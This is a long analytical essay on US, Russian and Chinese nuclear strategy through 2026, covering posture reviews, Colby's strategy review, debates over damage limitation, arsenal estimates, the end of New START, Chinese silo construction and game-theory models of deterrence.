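In its 2018 posture review, the first Trump administration worried that Russia might use a few low-yield weapons to win a regional war, assuming that an American president would not answer with much larger ones. The Pentagon therefore proposed "expanding flexible U.S. nuclear options now, to include low-yield options" (quoted in CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, 2026). The Pentagon argued that these weapons would make nuclear war less likely, because an enemy that expected a reply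 in kind would gain nothing by using nuclear weapons first. The Navy then received the W76-2, a low-yield warhead for its Trident missiles, and the administration began work on the SLCM-N, a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines.

Trump's officials wanted China to draw the same lesson about limited nuclear use, but they also sought "a meaningful dialogue with China" about nuclear policy. They widened the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States might use nuclear weapons first to include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Clinton's officials had also left open the possibility of nuclear use in response to chemical or biological weapons.

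As a candidate, Joe Biden had endorsed a declaration that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack. In his 2022 posture review, he rejected both that declaration and a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, on the grounds that either would bring "an unacceptable level of risk", according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. His officials instead promised "a very high bar" for nuclear use, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Biden Administration’s Nuclear Posture Review* reports. They also wrote that nearly simultaneous conflicts with two nuclear-armed states would count as an extreme circumstance. American conventional forces might be too small for two such wars, and nuclear weapons were a possible substitute.

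Biden issued his employment guidance in 2024, reportedly in April. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) followed in November, and its drafters saw "more continuity than change" in the president's instructions. The United States had to:

- be able to deter Russia, China and North Korea "simultaneously in peacetime, crisis, and conflict";
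- threaten, first of all, "what adversaries value most";
- keep counterforce weapons to reduce enemies' ability to use nuclear weapons against the United States and its allies;
- attach a concept for "favorably managing escalation" to every plan for answering a limited attack;
- keep the ability to launch while under attack, without depending on it.

The instruction on counterforce weapons describes damage limitation without using the term. The last instruction is close to the position Carter, Reagan and Clinton took on launch on warning.

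Biden left open what the United States needed to be able to do to Russia and China at the same time. Mount and Kristensen (2024), in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, focus on the word "deter". To deter both countries, the United States needs enough surviving warheads to do unacceptable damage to each. To limit the damage from both, it would have to attack the missiles of both, and the requirement would grow with every silo China built. Biden asked only for deterrence, but he never said that limiting damage was unnecessary. Mount and Kristensen expected many people to keep assuming that it was required, which would support the case for a larger arsenal.

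The Pentagon also wrote in 2024 that the size of US forces might need to change. Arms Control Today notes that the 2020 report did not mention a possible increase, and that a White House official, Pranay Vaddi, had already warned of one in June 2024. In 2013, Obama had thought a third of the deployed force was unnecessary.

### Why Washington does not call itself vulnerable to China

According to Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, Beijing has asked the United States to recognise mutual vulnerability, but American governments have traditionally refused. They prefer to talk about "strategic stability" with China, which commits them to much less.

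In January 2022 the United States joined China, Russia, Britain and France in affirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", words that the Arms Control Association (2026) traces to Reagan and Gorbachev. Affirming this does not mean accepting vulnerability, because a government may think that nobody would win a nuclear war and still spend heavily on damage limitation.

One reason for the refusal is the fear of losing allies. Japan and South Korea rely on an American promise to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. If Washington announced that China could destroy American cities in return, they might doubt that promise and build their own weapons. Creedon, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Defining U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Policy for an Uncertain World*, say that many allies already fear the United States would never risk a war for them unless it did something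 to "immunize" its own territory. The paper also identifies signs of interest in nuclear weapons in South Korea, Japan, Poland and Germany.

The other main reason is Taiwan. If Chinese leaders were certain of a nuclear stalemate, they might feel freer to start a conventional war, as in the stability-instability paradox. Some strategists would therefore prefer to leave them uncertain. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, cites Vipin Narang, one of Creedon's co-authors, for the idea of a "downdraft effect", in which nuclear instability makes an enemy more cautious about starting any war.

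People who want Washington to acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China say that refusing to do so does not protect any American city. If Chinese planners conclude from American missiles, submarines and interceptors that the United States is trying to escape retaliation, they can build more weapons or prepare to fire earlier. An acknowledgment might make them less likely to do either, but only if American forces changed to match it.

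The argument about allies seems the weaker objection. For decades the United States promised to defend Western Europe even though the Soviet Union could destroy the United States, and the alliance survived. But the Europeans were hard to reassure: the British defence secretary Denis Healey said that reassuring them took ninety-five percent credibility, while deterring the Russians took only five. The argument about Taiwan depends on Chinese leaders believing that the United States might strike their nuclear forces first, which becomes harder to believe as those forces grow.

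### The 2026 review

Trump's second administration did not write a new posture review. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he planned no formal review because the declaratory policy from Trump's first term (public statements about when the United States might use nuclear weapons) was "very good". Two days later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026), he told a House committee that his team was "thinking about a nuclear strategy" for a few problems he could not discuss in public. New START had expired in February, leaving American and Russian strategic forces without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972.

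Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary of defense, named the project on 17 March, when he told a House subcommittee that Colby's office and Strategic Command, led by Admiral Richard Correll, were conducting a "nuclear strategy review". The review would address the "two-peer problem" of China and Russia, including how many weapons the United States needed. Kadlec wanted the United States to be able to deter both countries even during a major conventional war with one of them. *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang 2026) also quotes his written statement that the arsenal's role with China was "not to fight and win a nuclear war". Clinton's officials had explained PDD-60 in much the same way.

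Colby explained his own reasoning in a May speech at the National War College, published as *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (Colby, 2026). He said that survivable nuclear arsenals put "profound limits" on what a rational state can achieve by force, because a defeated nuclear power could still devastate the winner. He therefore gave up on escalation dominance, the ability to prevail at every level of a widening war so that the enemy never gains by escalating. He thought it "not realistically attainable at a credible level of cost and risk" against a major nuclear power.

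Colby proposed "favorable escalation management". If China invaded Taiwan and American and allied forces sank enough of the fleet to stop the landing, China's leaders would have to choose between accepting failure and escalating. If the landing succeeded, an American president would have to make that choice, which Colby wants to avoid, mainly with conventional defences. Limited strikes would come later if the enemy kept fighting, to push it towards a settlement.

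CSIS, a Washington think tank, treats this emphasis on managing escalation as a notable departure from earlier strategy documents, though Biden had already required plans for "favorably managing escalation" in 2024. Colby's innovation was to connect the idea to an open admission that dominance could not be achieved.

He repeated the admission on 5 August at Strategic Command's annual conference in Omaha. He said that because the United States and China both had nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Liang thinks this came close to acknowledging mutual vulnerability. Colby was less worried about a mass attack on the United States than about a regional war in which someone used a few nuclear weapons and the fighting spread. He wanted "rational nuclear options" for that case, because the president would either refuse to use the existing large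 ones or, by using them, cause a catastrophe out of proportion to the dispute.

NBC News had reported a few hours earlier that the review would put less emphasis on strategic forces and on damage limitation. Every administration since 2001 had kept damage limitation in some form, so this would be a real change, though "less emphasis" is vague. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters that the United States would probably keep the ability to limit damage from either Russia or China, and that the administration was only putting off the problem of doing so against both at once. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports his comments and Correll's case for more kinds of regional weapons and launchers, which Correll argued would make an enemy less sure what it faced and so more reluctant to use nuclear weapons first.

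Colby said in Omaha that the Pentagon would not release the review and that he had no change of policy to announce. The review was still under way in September, and by early December 2026 the Pentagon had not announced its completion or results. The first public sign may be the report that the law requires before new guidance takes effect, and that report could be brief.

Colby's remark also did not accept mutual vulnerability in the full sense. In its National Defense Strategy of January 2026, the administration promised that the United States would never "be left vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". It also asked Congress for $17.5 billion for one year of Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence.

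### The dispute over damage limitation

The NBC report alarmed some Republicans in Congress. A senior staffer told the network that it was hard to imagine a study more at odds with Trump's stated position on the nuclear deterrent. Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had already complained in March that the new defence strategy lacked urgency about nuclear threats. His remarks are in the transcript of the committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026).

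People who want to keep strategic superiority argue that limited nuclear options do not work without it. If the United States fired a few low-yield weapons at a Chinese invasion fleet, China would have to decide whether to reply. If the United States could then destroy most of China's remaining missiles, China would have a strong reason to stop. If most of those missiles would survive, China could hit an American base in return, and the president would have to take the next step without any advantage. Colby counters that such superiority is no longer available at a reasonable price. Nobody has tested either theory in a war between nuclear powers.

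Creedon and her four co-authors, all former Pentagon officials who have served under presidents of one party or the other, start from what enemy leaders care about. They say that US intelligence has reportedly found the same priorities in Moscow and Beijing for fifty years:

- the survival of the regime;
- the security services that keep it in power;
- key military forces, including nuclear ones;
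- the defence industry.

They warn against assuming that whatever would deter an American would also deter Putin and Xi. To threaten all of these targets in Russia and China, they want a "somewhat larger" force, beginning with warheads loaded from storage onto existing missiles. They are asking for enough weapons to cover the target list rather than for superiority, and they do not want to match the combined Russian and Chinese totals. They note that the United States has had fewer warheads than Russia for two decades.

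They also think regional weapons are not enough on their own. They argue that unless the United States has more strategic forces, an enemy could escalate until it threatened the American homeland and split the United States from its allies. But if the United States lacked regional weapons, an enemy could take small pieces of allied territory and leave the president a choice between "going big or going home".

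A target list of this kind does not necessarily require damage limitation. A president might threaten missile silos because Xi values them, or because destroying them would save American cities. Threatening what Xi values requires only a credible threat to destroy the silos at some point, while saving cities requires hitting them before the missiles launch. The paper does not clearly separate these purposes, and much of the cost of a counterforce strategy comes from trying to save cities.

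In the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang argue for discarding damage limitation. They write that it has driven up American and Russian weapon numbers for decades and gives Russia or China a reason to launch early in a crisis, before American weapons can arrive. They say that without it the United States would have no plausible reason to add weapons when China does. That claim is too strong, because the regime and industrial targets on Creedon's list would still need warheads, and a larger Chinese force could threaten more American warheads. But the number of warheads required would grow much more slowly than if it were tied to the number of Chinese silos.

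Kimball and Liang oppose the other half of Colby's plan. They doubt anyone could keep a nuclear exchange small, and they note that the United States already has two low-yield weapons, the W76-2 and the B61-12 bomb, and is developing the SLCM-N. Because Washington has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first, they think adding more such weapons would signal an intention to use them first. Correll says the purpose is deterrence "first and foremost". But Colby's earlier writing gives the critics some support. In 2022 he and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industry in a war over Taiwan.

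Colby's own argument also has a problem. He said in May that contests in enduring pain tend to favour the side that cares more, and that in a war near China this would probably be China. The commentator strategicsimplicity writes in *The Incompleteness Theorem* that an adversary may use nuclear threats to keep the United States out of a war, or to end the war on the adversary's own terms, if it thinks the United States cannot rationally risk its survival for a lesser interest. A small American nuclear strike would not change which side cares more, and China could answer with a small strike of its own. The problem is smaller if the strike stops the invasion itself, because the United States would then not have to outlast China. Colby's critics have a stronger case against these nuclear options than against his rejection of dominance.

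### From guidance to war plans

Presidential guidance sometimes changes the war plans. The Federation of American Scientists' *White House Guidance Led to New Nuclear Strike Plans Against Proliferators* describes a declassified Strategic Command document from the Bush years. The SIOP already included some targets in smaller states, but a former Pentagon official said that in the 1990s there were "no immediate plans on the shelf" to give bomber or missile crews. After the White House issued new guidance, planners added ready-made strikes on several regional states to the main war plan. The document gives outsiders a rare chance to compare guidance with the resulting plans.

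More often they see only a summary, released late. Trump issued guidance in April 2019, and the public report appeared after the 2020 election. Biden's report also came out after an election, before the military had turned his guidance into new plans. Mount and Kristensen point out that this left his officials little time to work with the planners. The next president could revise the guidance before it had much effect.

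Public guidance is good evidence of what a president was prepared to authorise and what the government was willing to admit. It does not include the target lists or show whether an attack on Russian or Chinese missiles would succeed. Nixon and Carter both found that planners could take years to produce the options a president had asked for, so plans may lag behind the guidance.

Russian and Chinese planners have even less reason to rely on it. If Colby's review reduces the emphasis on damage limitation, they will compare it with what the United States builds. Congress has already paid to reopen missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines and ordered the Pentagon to plan for extra warheads on Minuteman missiles. According to CSIS, the land-based force could carry twice its present number of warheads. These changes would make American forces better at attacking silos, whatever their stated purpose.

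## What Russia and China declare and what they build

Outsiders can judge Russia and China the way Russian and Chinese planners judge the United States, by comparing official statements with the forces each government builds. Neither government would admit to doubting its ability to retaliate, so its weapons are often better evidence. A government that trusted its ability to retaliate could stop at a moderate number of submarines and mobile missiles, and could wait for an attack to land before responding. One that keeps buying new ways to get warheads past defenses, or trains crews to launch within minutes, may doubt that ability, or may want the weapons for another purpose, such as a regional war.

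### The three arsenals in 2026

Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists produce the most widely used public estimates of nuclear forces. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives totals for January 2026. The table below adds breakdowns by weapon from *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (both Kristensen and colleagues, 2026). "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

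| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Military stockpile, deployed and stored | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Total, including retired warheads | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 |
| For submarines | 970 (55% of deployed) | 704 (39% of deployed) | 72 (12% of stockpile) |
| For mobile land launchers | none | 558 (31% of deployed) | 288 (46% of stockpile) |

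The Chinese percentages are shares of the whole stockpile because China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage. Of its 288 warheads for mobile missiles, about 100 are for the DF-26, whose 4,000-kilometre range is too short to reach the continental United States.

These shares overstate how much each country could hide, because some submarines are always in port and missile trucks spend much of their time in garrison. Even so, about 70 percent of Russia's deployed warheads are on launchers that can move.

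The American figures are the most reliable. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) bases its US estimate on Washington's declassified count of 3,748 warheads in September 2023. Russia and China publish no such count, and Russia has stopped sharing the treaty data that outsiders relied on to check their estimates.

### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could have 800 launchers and bombers in all, counting those not deployed (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, which partly explains why the estimate of 1,796 warheads for Russia is above the 1,550 limit.

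New START expired on 5 February 2026, but much of it had stopped working earlier. Putin suspended Russian participation in 2023, and Russia last declared its warhead count, 1,549, for September 2022. The US State Department said in January 2025 that Russia had probably stayed near the limit in 2024 and might have gone slightly over it at times.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States refused, and Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called the treaty a "bad deal". The podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. When those six months ended, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington was still refusing talks under current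 conditions.

Donald Trump wants a cap on nuclear weapons that includes China, and in May he said Xi Jinping had responded very positively to the idea (Associated Press, *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China*, 2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and did not mention reductions. China has always rejected three-way cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

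Neither Russia nor the United States needs to build new warheads to exceed the old limits. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia could increase its deployed force by up to 60 percent using stored warheads. Loading the bombers would take hours or days, the submarines months, and the land-based missiles several years. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said in July that Washington had confirmed it was ready to use that reserve and to convert some aircraft back to nuclear missions (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*, a report by the Russian state broadcaster).

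More deployed warheads would let each side target more of the other's silos, but would also let its own submarines retaliate with more warheads. Losing information about the other side's forces may do more harm, because planners who cannot check the other side's numbers tend to assume the worst.

Putin's offer is also evidence that Russia thinks its force is large enough to retaliate. A government that doubted this would be unlikely to offer a freeze, although the freeze would have bound the United States too. After the treaty expired, Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

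### When Russia says it would use nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Putin approved a new version of Russia's public nuclear doctrine. He listed five circumstances in which Russia could use nuclear weapons:

1. It has reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies.
2. An enemy uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies or Russian forces abroad.
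3. An enemy attacks government or military facilities whose loss would disrupt a Russian nuclear response.
4. A conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus.
5. It has reliable data that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off and crossed the Russian border.

Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine already allowed a nuclear launch on warning of a ballistic missile attack, and it also covered attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response. In 2024 Putin extended acting on warning to mass raids by aircraft and drones. These provisions suggest that the government expects an enemy to attack its nuclear forces and command posts, possibly with non-nuclear weapons, and does not want to wait to see what survives.

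The provision on conventional attack seems to have a different purpose. Russia's 2020 policy allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". Putin loosened that condition while trying to keep NATO out of the war in Ukraine, so the change probably reflects that war more than Russia's trust in its submarines.

Kristensen and colleagues doubt that outsiders can tell whether Russia's military changed its plans. The doctrine does not commit Putin to a nuclear reply. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones apparently destroyed seven bombers of a type that carries nuclear cruise missiles, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. *The Risks of Getting Russian and Chinese Nuclear Strategy Wrong* (Cunningham and Ven Bruusgaard, 2026) warns more generally about misreading when the major powers would strike first.

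Russia's silo and submarine missiles always carry their warheads and can launch within minutes. The order must come from Putin and either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff, the only other people thought to have the briefcases that authorise a launch. An enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing all three at once.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if an attack cut off its leadership. According to former Soviet officers who described it after the Cold War, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis, and a small crew in a deep bunker would then wait. If contact with Moscow was lost and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the crew could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011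 that Perimeter was still on duty. Russia also has three Sirena-M missiles, in service since 2022, which carry transmitters for launch codes in place of warheads.

Perimeter can make a leader less hasty, because he knows that retaliation will happen without him and does not have to decide in the few minutes before the warheads arrive. But such a system deters only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet government kept it secret.

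### Weapons built to get past defences

Putin presented a group of new nuclear weapons in a speech in March 2018, describing them as a response to the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Three of them would reach their targets by unusual routes:

- Avangard is a glider that a rocket carries to the edge of space. It then manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound, so an interceptor cannot easily predict its path.
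- Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear engine. Russia claimed that it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in October 2025.
- Poseidon is a very large nuclear-armed torpedo. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives it a speed of 100 knots and a range of up to 10,000 kilometres.

Burevestnik averaged roughly the speed of an airliner on that test, and Poseidon would need more than two days to cover its full range. Neither would work in a surprise attack on missile silos, because the silos would be empty long before it arrived. Both make sense as weapons for retaliation, which is fairly good evidence that Russia worries that its retaliation might not get through.

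Russia's worry about American missile defence makes sense if the interceptors have to stop only the warheads that survive an American first strike. The United States has only a few dozen interceptors for long-range missiles, and Russia has about 1,600 warheads on its ballistic missiles. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of those warheads, Russia would have about 80 left, and a few dozen interceptors, or the much larger number that a future president might build, would begin to matter. Kristensen and colleagues describe a long-held conviction among Russian leaders that American missile defence is a real future risk to their ability to retaliate. China shares the complaint. In May 2026 it joined Russia in condemning Trump's planned Golden Dome shield, as Reuters' *Xi and Putin Unite in Criticism of US* (2026) reports.

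These weapons make up only a small part of Russia's force, though. Russia has deployed 12 Avangards. Burevestnik has had several catastrophic failures and may enter service around 2028, and the first submarine designed to carry Poseidon only left its building hall in November 2025. All three weapons are insurance against future defences. Kristensen and colleagues think prestige and parity with the United States also drive Russia's wider modernisation.

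Sarmat, a heavy missile from the same speech, fits the insurance explanation less well. Each one would sit in a known silo with perhaps ten warheads, so an attacker could destroy all ten with one or two of its own. A missile like that is best fired first or on warning of an attack. Russia's 40 older Voevoda missiles have the same weakness. In May 2026, Russia tested Sarmat successfully for the first time in four years.

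### China's small force

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first, "at any time and under any circumstances". It also says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level national security requires. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the government has never defined this minimum.

For decades China's minimum deterrent was very small. For much of that time only about twenty of its missiles could reach the continental United States, and as late as 2020 the Pentagon put its whole warhead stockpile in the low 200s. China stored its warheads away from the missiles, hid launchers in mountain tunnels and published no numbers. An attacker might well have destroyed nearly the entire force, but could not be sure of doing so. Chinese leaders apparently thought the risk of losing a few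 cities would deter an American president.

This was much less than McNamara's assured destruction. China relied on the enemy's uncertainty, which suited a poor country with little interest in matching the superpowers. But that reliance became riskier as American missiles grew more accurate and satellites found more launchers.

### Silos, submarines and early warning

China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts in 2020, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The silos are about three kilometres apart and out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. Including these silos, China now has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, more than either the United States or Russia.

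Nobody outside China knows how many of the new silos hold missiles. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of loading on that scale, though China could have loaded the missiles between images. They can reach the Pentagon's total of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

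The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its earlier forecasts have often been too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted more than 800 by 1994, and in 1999 it predicted over 460 by 2020, about twice the real number. The Pentagon reported slower production in 2024 and no longer publishes its forecast of 1,500 by 2035. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads but would need to make more to go well beyond that.

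China has six missile submarines, each with 12 missiles. The newer JL-3 missiles have a range of at least 9,000 kilometres, which lets the submarines threaten more of the United States while staying closer to China. The Pentagon says one submarine is at sea almost all the time. American officials have said privately that submarines on patrol carry nuclear warheads, but nobody has confirmed this. If the officials are right, China may have only about 12 warheads hidden at sea on a normal day.

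Chinese planners are also preparing what they call an "early warning counterstrike", which is close to launch on warning. According to the Pentagon, Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars would then confirm the attack before the missile landed. In a 2021 exercise, instructors told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander launched immediately instead of moving his troops away as he normally would. The Chinese report on the exercise did not specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional.

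Kristensen and colleagues think this evidence does not prove a new policy. China could use the same radars and drills to disperse its forces in a crisis. Most of its warheads are still in storage, and it cannot launch a warhead on warning from a mountain depot. China says it would raise its alert level when it faces a nuclear threat, and war would probably follow a period of tension that gave crews time to attach the warheads.

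Beijing may also doubt its own officers. In 2024 American intelligence reported corruption in the missile force so serious that some silo lids did not open properly, and Xi has purged several of its commanders. Either problem would give a leader reason to keep the warheads under central control and to want more missiles than a reliable force would need.

### Why China is building

Tong Zhao (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, describes how differently China and the United States interpret the same weapons. Chinese analysts usually judge a country's nuclear strategy by whether it would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it hopes to win a nuclear war. They think the United States fails on both counts, and cite American posture reviews, official interest in damage limitation and the American academic debate about disarming an enemy,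 to which Lieber and Press contributed. American strategists assume that any nuclear power will use its weapons for coercion, so they expect Beijing to threaten escalation if it is losing a conventional war. Each government regards its own forces as a response to the other's.

Zhao's account supports the view that China is building out of fear of an American first strike backed by missile defence. A government with that fear would want silos, submarines and early warning. But fear does not explain the timing. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Chinese planners could read about the end of MAD in Foreign Affairs in 2006, yet work on the silo fields did not begin until 2020. China may have needed the intervening years to develop and pay for solid-fuel missiles, or Xi may have wanted a larger arsenal than his predecessors did.

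The main rival explanation is that China has wider ambitions. Chinese documents now give nuclear forces a role in "strategic counterbalance", which Kristensen and colleagues take to mean making up for a military disadvantage against the United States. Beijing could want a larger arsenal so that Washington treats it as an equal, regardless of what retaliation requires. American officers have gone further and said that China wants to match or surpass the United States. The warhead numbers provide little evidence of that, since even 1,500 would be less than half the American stockpile. China's lead in intercontinental launchers fits a desire for status better, because foreign governments can count silos from space.

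Preparing for a war over Taiwan would explain some weapons that the other motives do not. The Pentagon believes China is probably developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons and that the DF-26, an accurate regional missile, would suit them. China might need small, accurate weapons to answer the limited American strikes that Colby has proposed, or to make such strikes itself, but it does not need them to threaten American cities in reply to a first strike. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's rule. Chinese officials have also said privately that a conventional attack on their nuclear forces might justify a nuclear reply, so the no-first-use promise may have exceptions.

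Taiwan also gives China a reason to want secure retaliation, because a nuclear stalemate might make a conventional invasion less dangerous for China. China could therefore be building the missiles out of fear or ambition, and only its secret decision records would show how Xi weighed the two. Fear of a first strike seems to best explain most of the new force. It would less easily explain the low-yield weapons, or a warhead total that keeps rising after the silos are full.

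### Restoring mutual destruction

Russia's new weapons do not show that it has stopped believing in MAD, because generals plan for bad cases and a missile ordered today must still work against the defences of the 2050s. The United States is also replacing almost its entire nuclear force, and few people conclude from this that it doubts its submarines. Putin's New START offer also suggests that Russia worries mainly about the future.

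China had more reason to worry than Russia, because its old force might not have survived a first strike. Its build-up is bringing it closer to an unmistakable second-strike capability, and in that sense is creating the same mutual vulnerability with the United States that the Soviet Union reached in the 1960s. American officials may also be right to call the build-up a new threat, given the risk of conflict over Taiwan.

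At two warheads per silo, the United States would need 640 warheads, more than a third of its deployed force, to attack all 320 new Chinese silos. It would have to target the empty ones too unless it knew which they were. That makes an attack harder, but silos also give China a reason to launch on warning, and a false alarm could then lead it to use nuclear weapons first, despite its promise not to. Submarines at sea would not create that pressure, but China has put far more of its new capacity in silos.

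## What game theory says about two nuclear powers

Warhead counts do not show whether a country's leaders would retaliate, or whether fear might lead them to fire first. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, can show what follows if leaders want and believe certain things, but not what Putin or Xi wants. Any numbers a theorist puts in are guesses. The examples below return to Northland and Southland, and their numbers measure how much leaders care about an outcome, rather than lives or money.

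### How likely retaliation has to be

Suppose Northland is considering a first strike on Southland. It values the present peace at zero, and its decision depends on three quantities:

- g is what Northland gains if Southland does not retaliate;
- L is what Northland loses if Southland does;
- r is the chance of retaliation, as Northland's leaders judge it.

A strike brings g with probability 1 − r and costs L with probability r. On average it pays only if (1 − r)g is larger than rL, so Northland holds back when

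r > g / (g + L)

If Northland would gain 10 from an attack that went unanswered and lose 990 if Southland retaliated, any chance of retaliation above 10/1,000, or 1 percent, makes attacking a losing bet. Southland therefore doesn't need to convince anyone that it would probably retaliate. The same reasoning lay behind China's old minimum deterrent.

Several probabilities determine r. Suppose Northland gives Southland's missiles a 50 percent chance of surviving, its leaders a 10 percent chance of firing them, and the warheads an 80 percent chance of getting through. Then r is 4 percent, still four times the threshold. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about a race to build artificial general intelligence, calculates how large the prize must be before a strike is worthwhile. As the chance of disarming the enemy falls towards zero, the required prize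 grows without limit.

Suppose Northland's government expects to lose k by doing nothing, perhaps because it is about to lose a war or fall from power. The threshold becomes (g + k)/(g + L). With k at 490, it rises from 1 percent to 50 percent, and if k is as large as L, even certain retaliation cannot deter. A deterrent that works easily in ordinary times can therefore fail against the same government in a crisis, even if its leader is rational.

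Real leaders also handle small risks inconsistently. Dallas Boyd points out that American officials treat almost any risk of nuclear terrorism as intolerable. Yet they keep offensive forces in a configuration suited to pre-emptive strikes, which implies accepting some risk of retaliation many times worse than a terrorist bomb. A leader who cannot tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a city is easier to deter than the formula predicts, while one who treats a 1 percent chance as zero is harder to deter.

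### Why the threat is hard to believe

Now suppose Northland has attacked. Southland's surviving submarines can fire back, but Northland still has 60 missiles and would use them on the cities it has spared. Call that further loss c. If Southland's leaders care only about saving what is left, they will not fire back, because doing so would bring on the loss c and gain them nothing. Northland can work this out beforehand and attack.

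Reasoning backward from the last move exposes a weakness in the threat. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test of rational play, now known as subgame perfection, which requires every player to choose rationally at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Southland's threat fails this test whenever c is above zero. If c is zero, Southland has no reason to prefer firing or holding fire, and the test allows either. Zagare and Kilgour (2009), in *Credibility and deterrence*, conclude that the central ideas of classical deterrence theory do not fit models of rational choice. They open by quoting Richard Nixon, "A rational deterrent cannot be based on irrational responses."

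A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. MAD is a condition of the weapons rather than a set of strategies, so it is not itself a Nash equilibrium, although it is often described as one. Whether mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium depends on the game.

| Game | Is mutual restraint a Nash equilibrium? | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation: Southland threatens to fire back if attacked | Yes, because Southland never has to fire | Southland might not want to carry out the threat |
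| Chicken: each side most wants to push while the other gives way | No | If Southland holds back, Northland does better by pushing |
| Surprise attack: both like peace best and fear an enemy first strike most | Yes | Both sides attacking is also an equilibrium |

Writers on nuclear rivalry most often model it as a game of Chicken. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare gives each side 3 points if both hold back, 4 if it alone pushes, 2 if only the other side pushes, and 1 if both push. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side can raise its score from 3 to 4 by pushing. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one side pushes and the other holds back. Zagare argues that theorists who use Chicken can explain the long peace only by assuming that leaders are rational when the other side deters them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

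He is right about Chicken, but the game is a crude model of a nuclear standoff because the players choose once, simultaneously, and neither can reply. Restraint becomes an equilibrium again if Southland can reply and its threat to do so is credible, meaning that Northland believes it would.

### Machines, anger and chance

One answer is for Southland to build a system that fires without human approval, so that Northland cannot count on Southland's leaders having second thoughts. The Soviet Perimeter system partly did this. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, adds that a government can let lower-ranking commanders decide to fire, so that an attacker must worry about the choices of many people.

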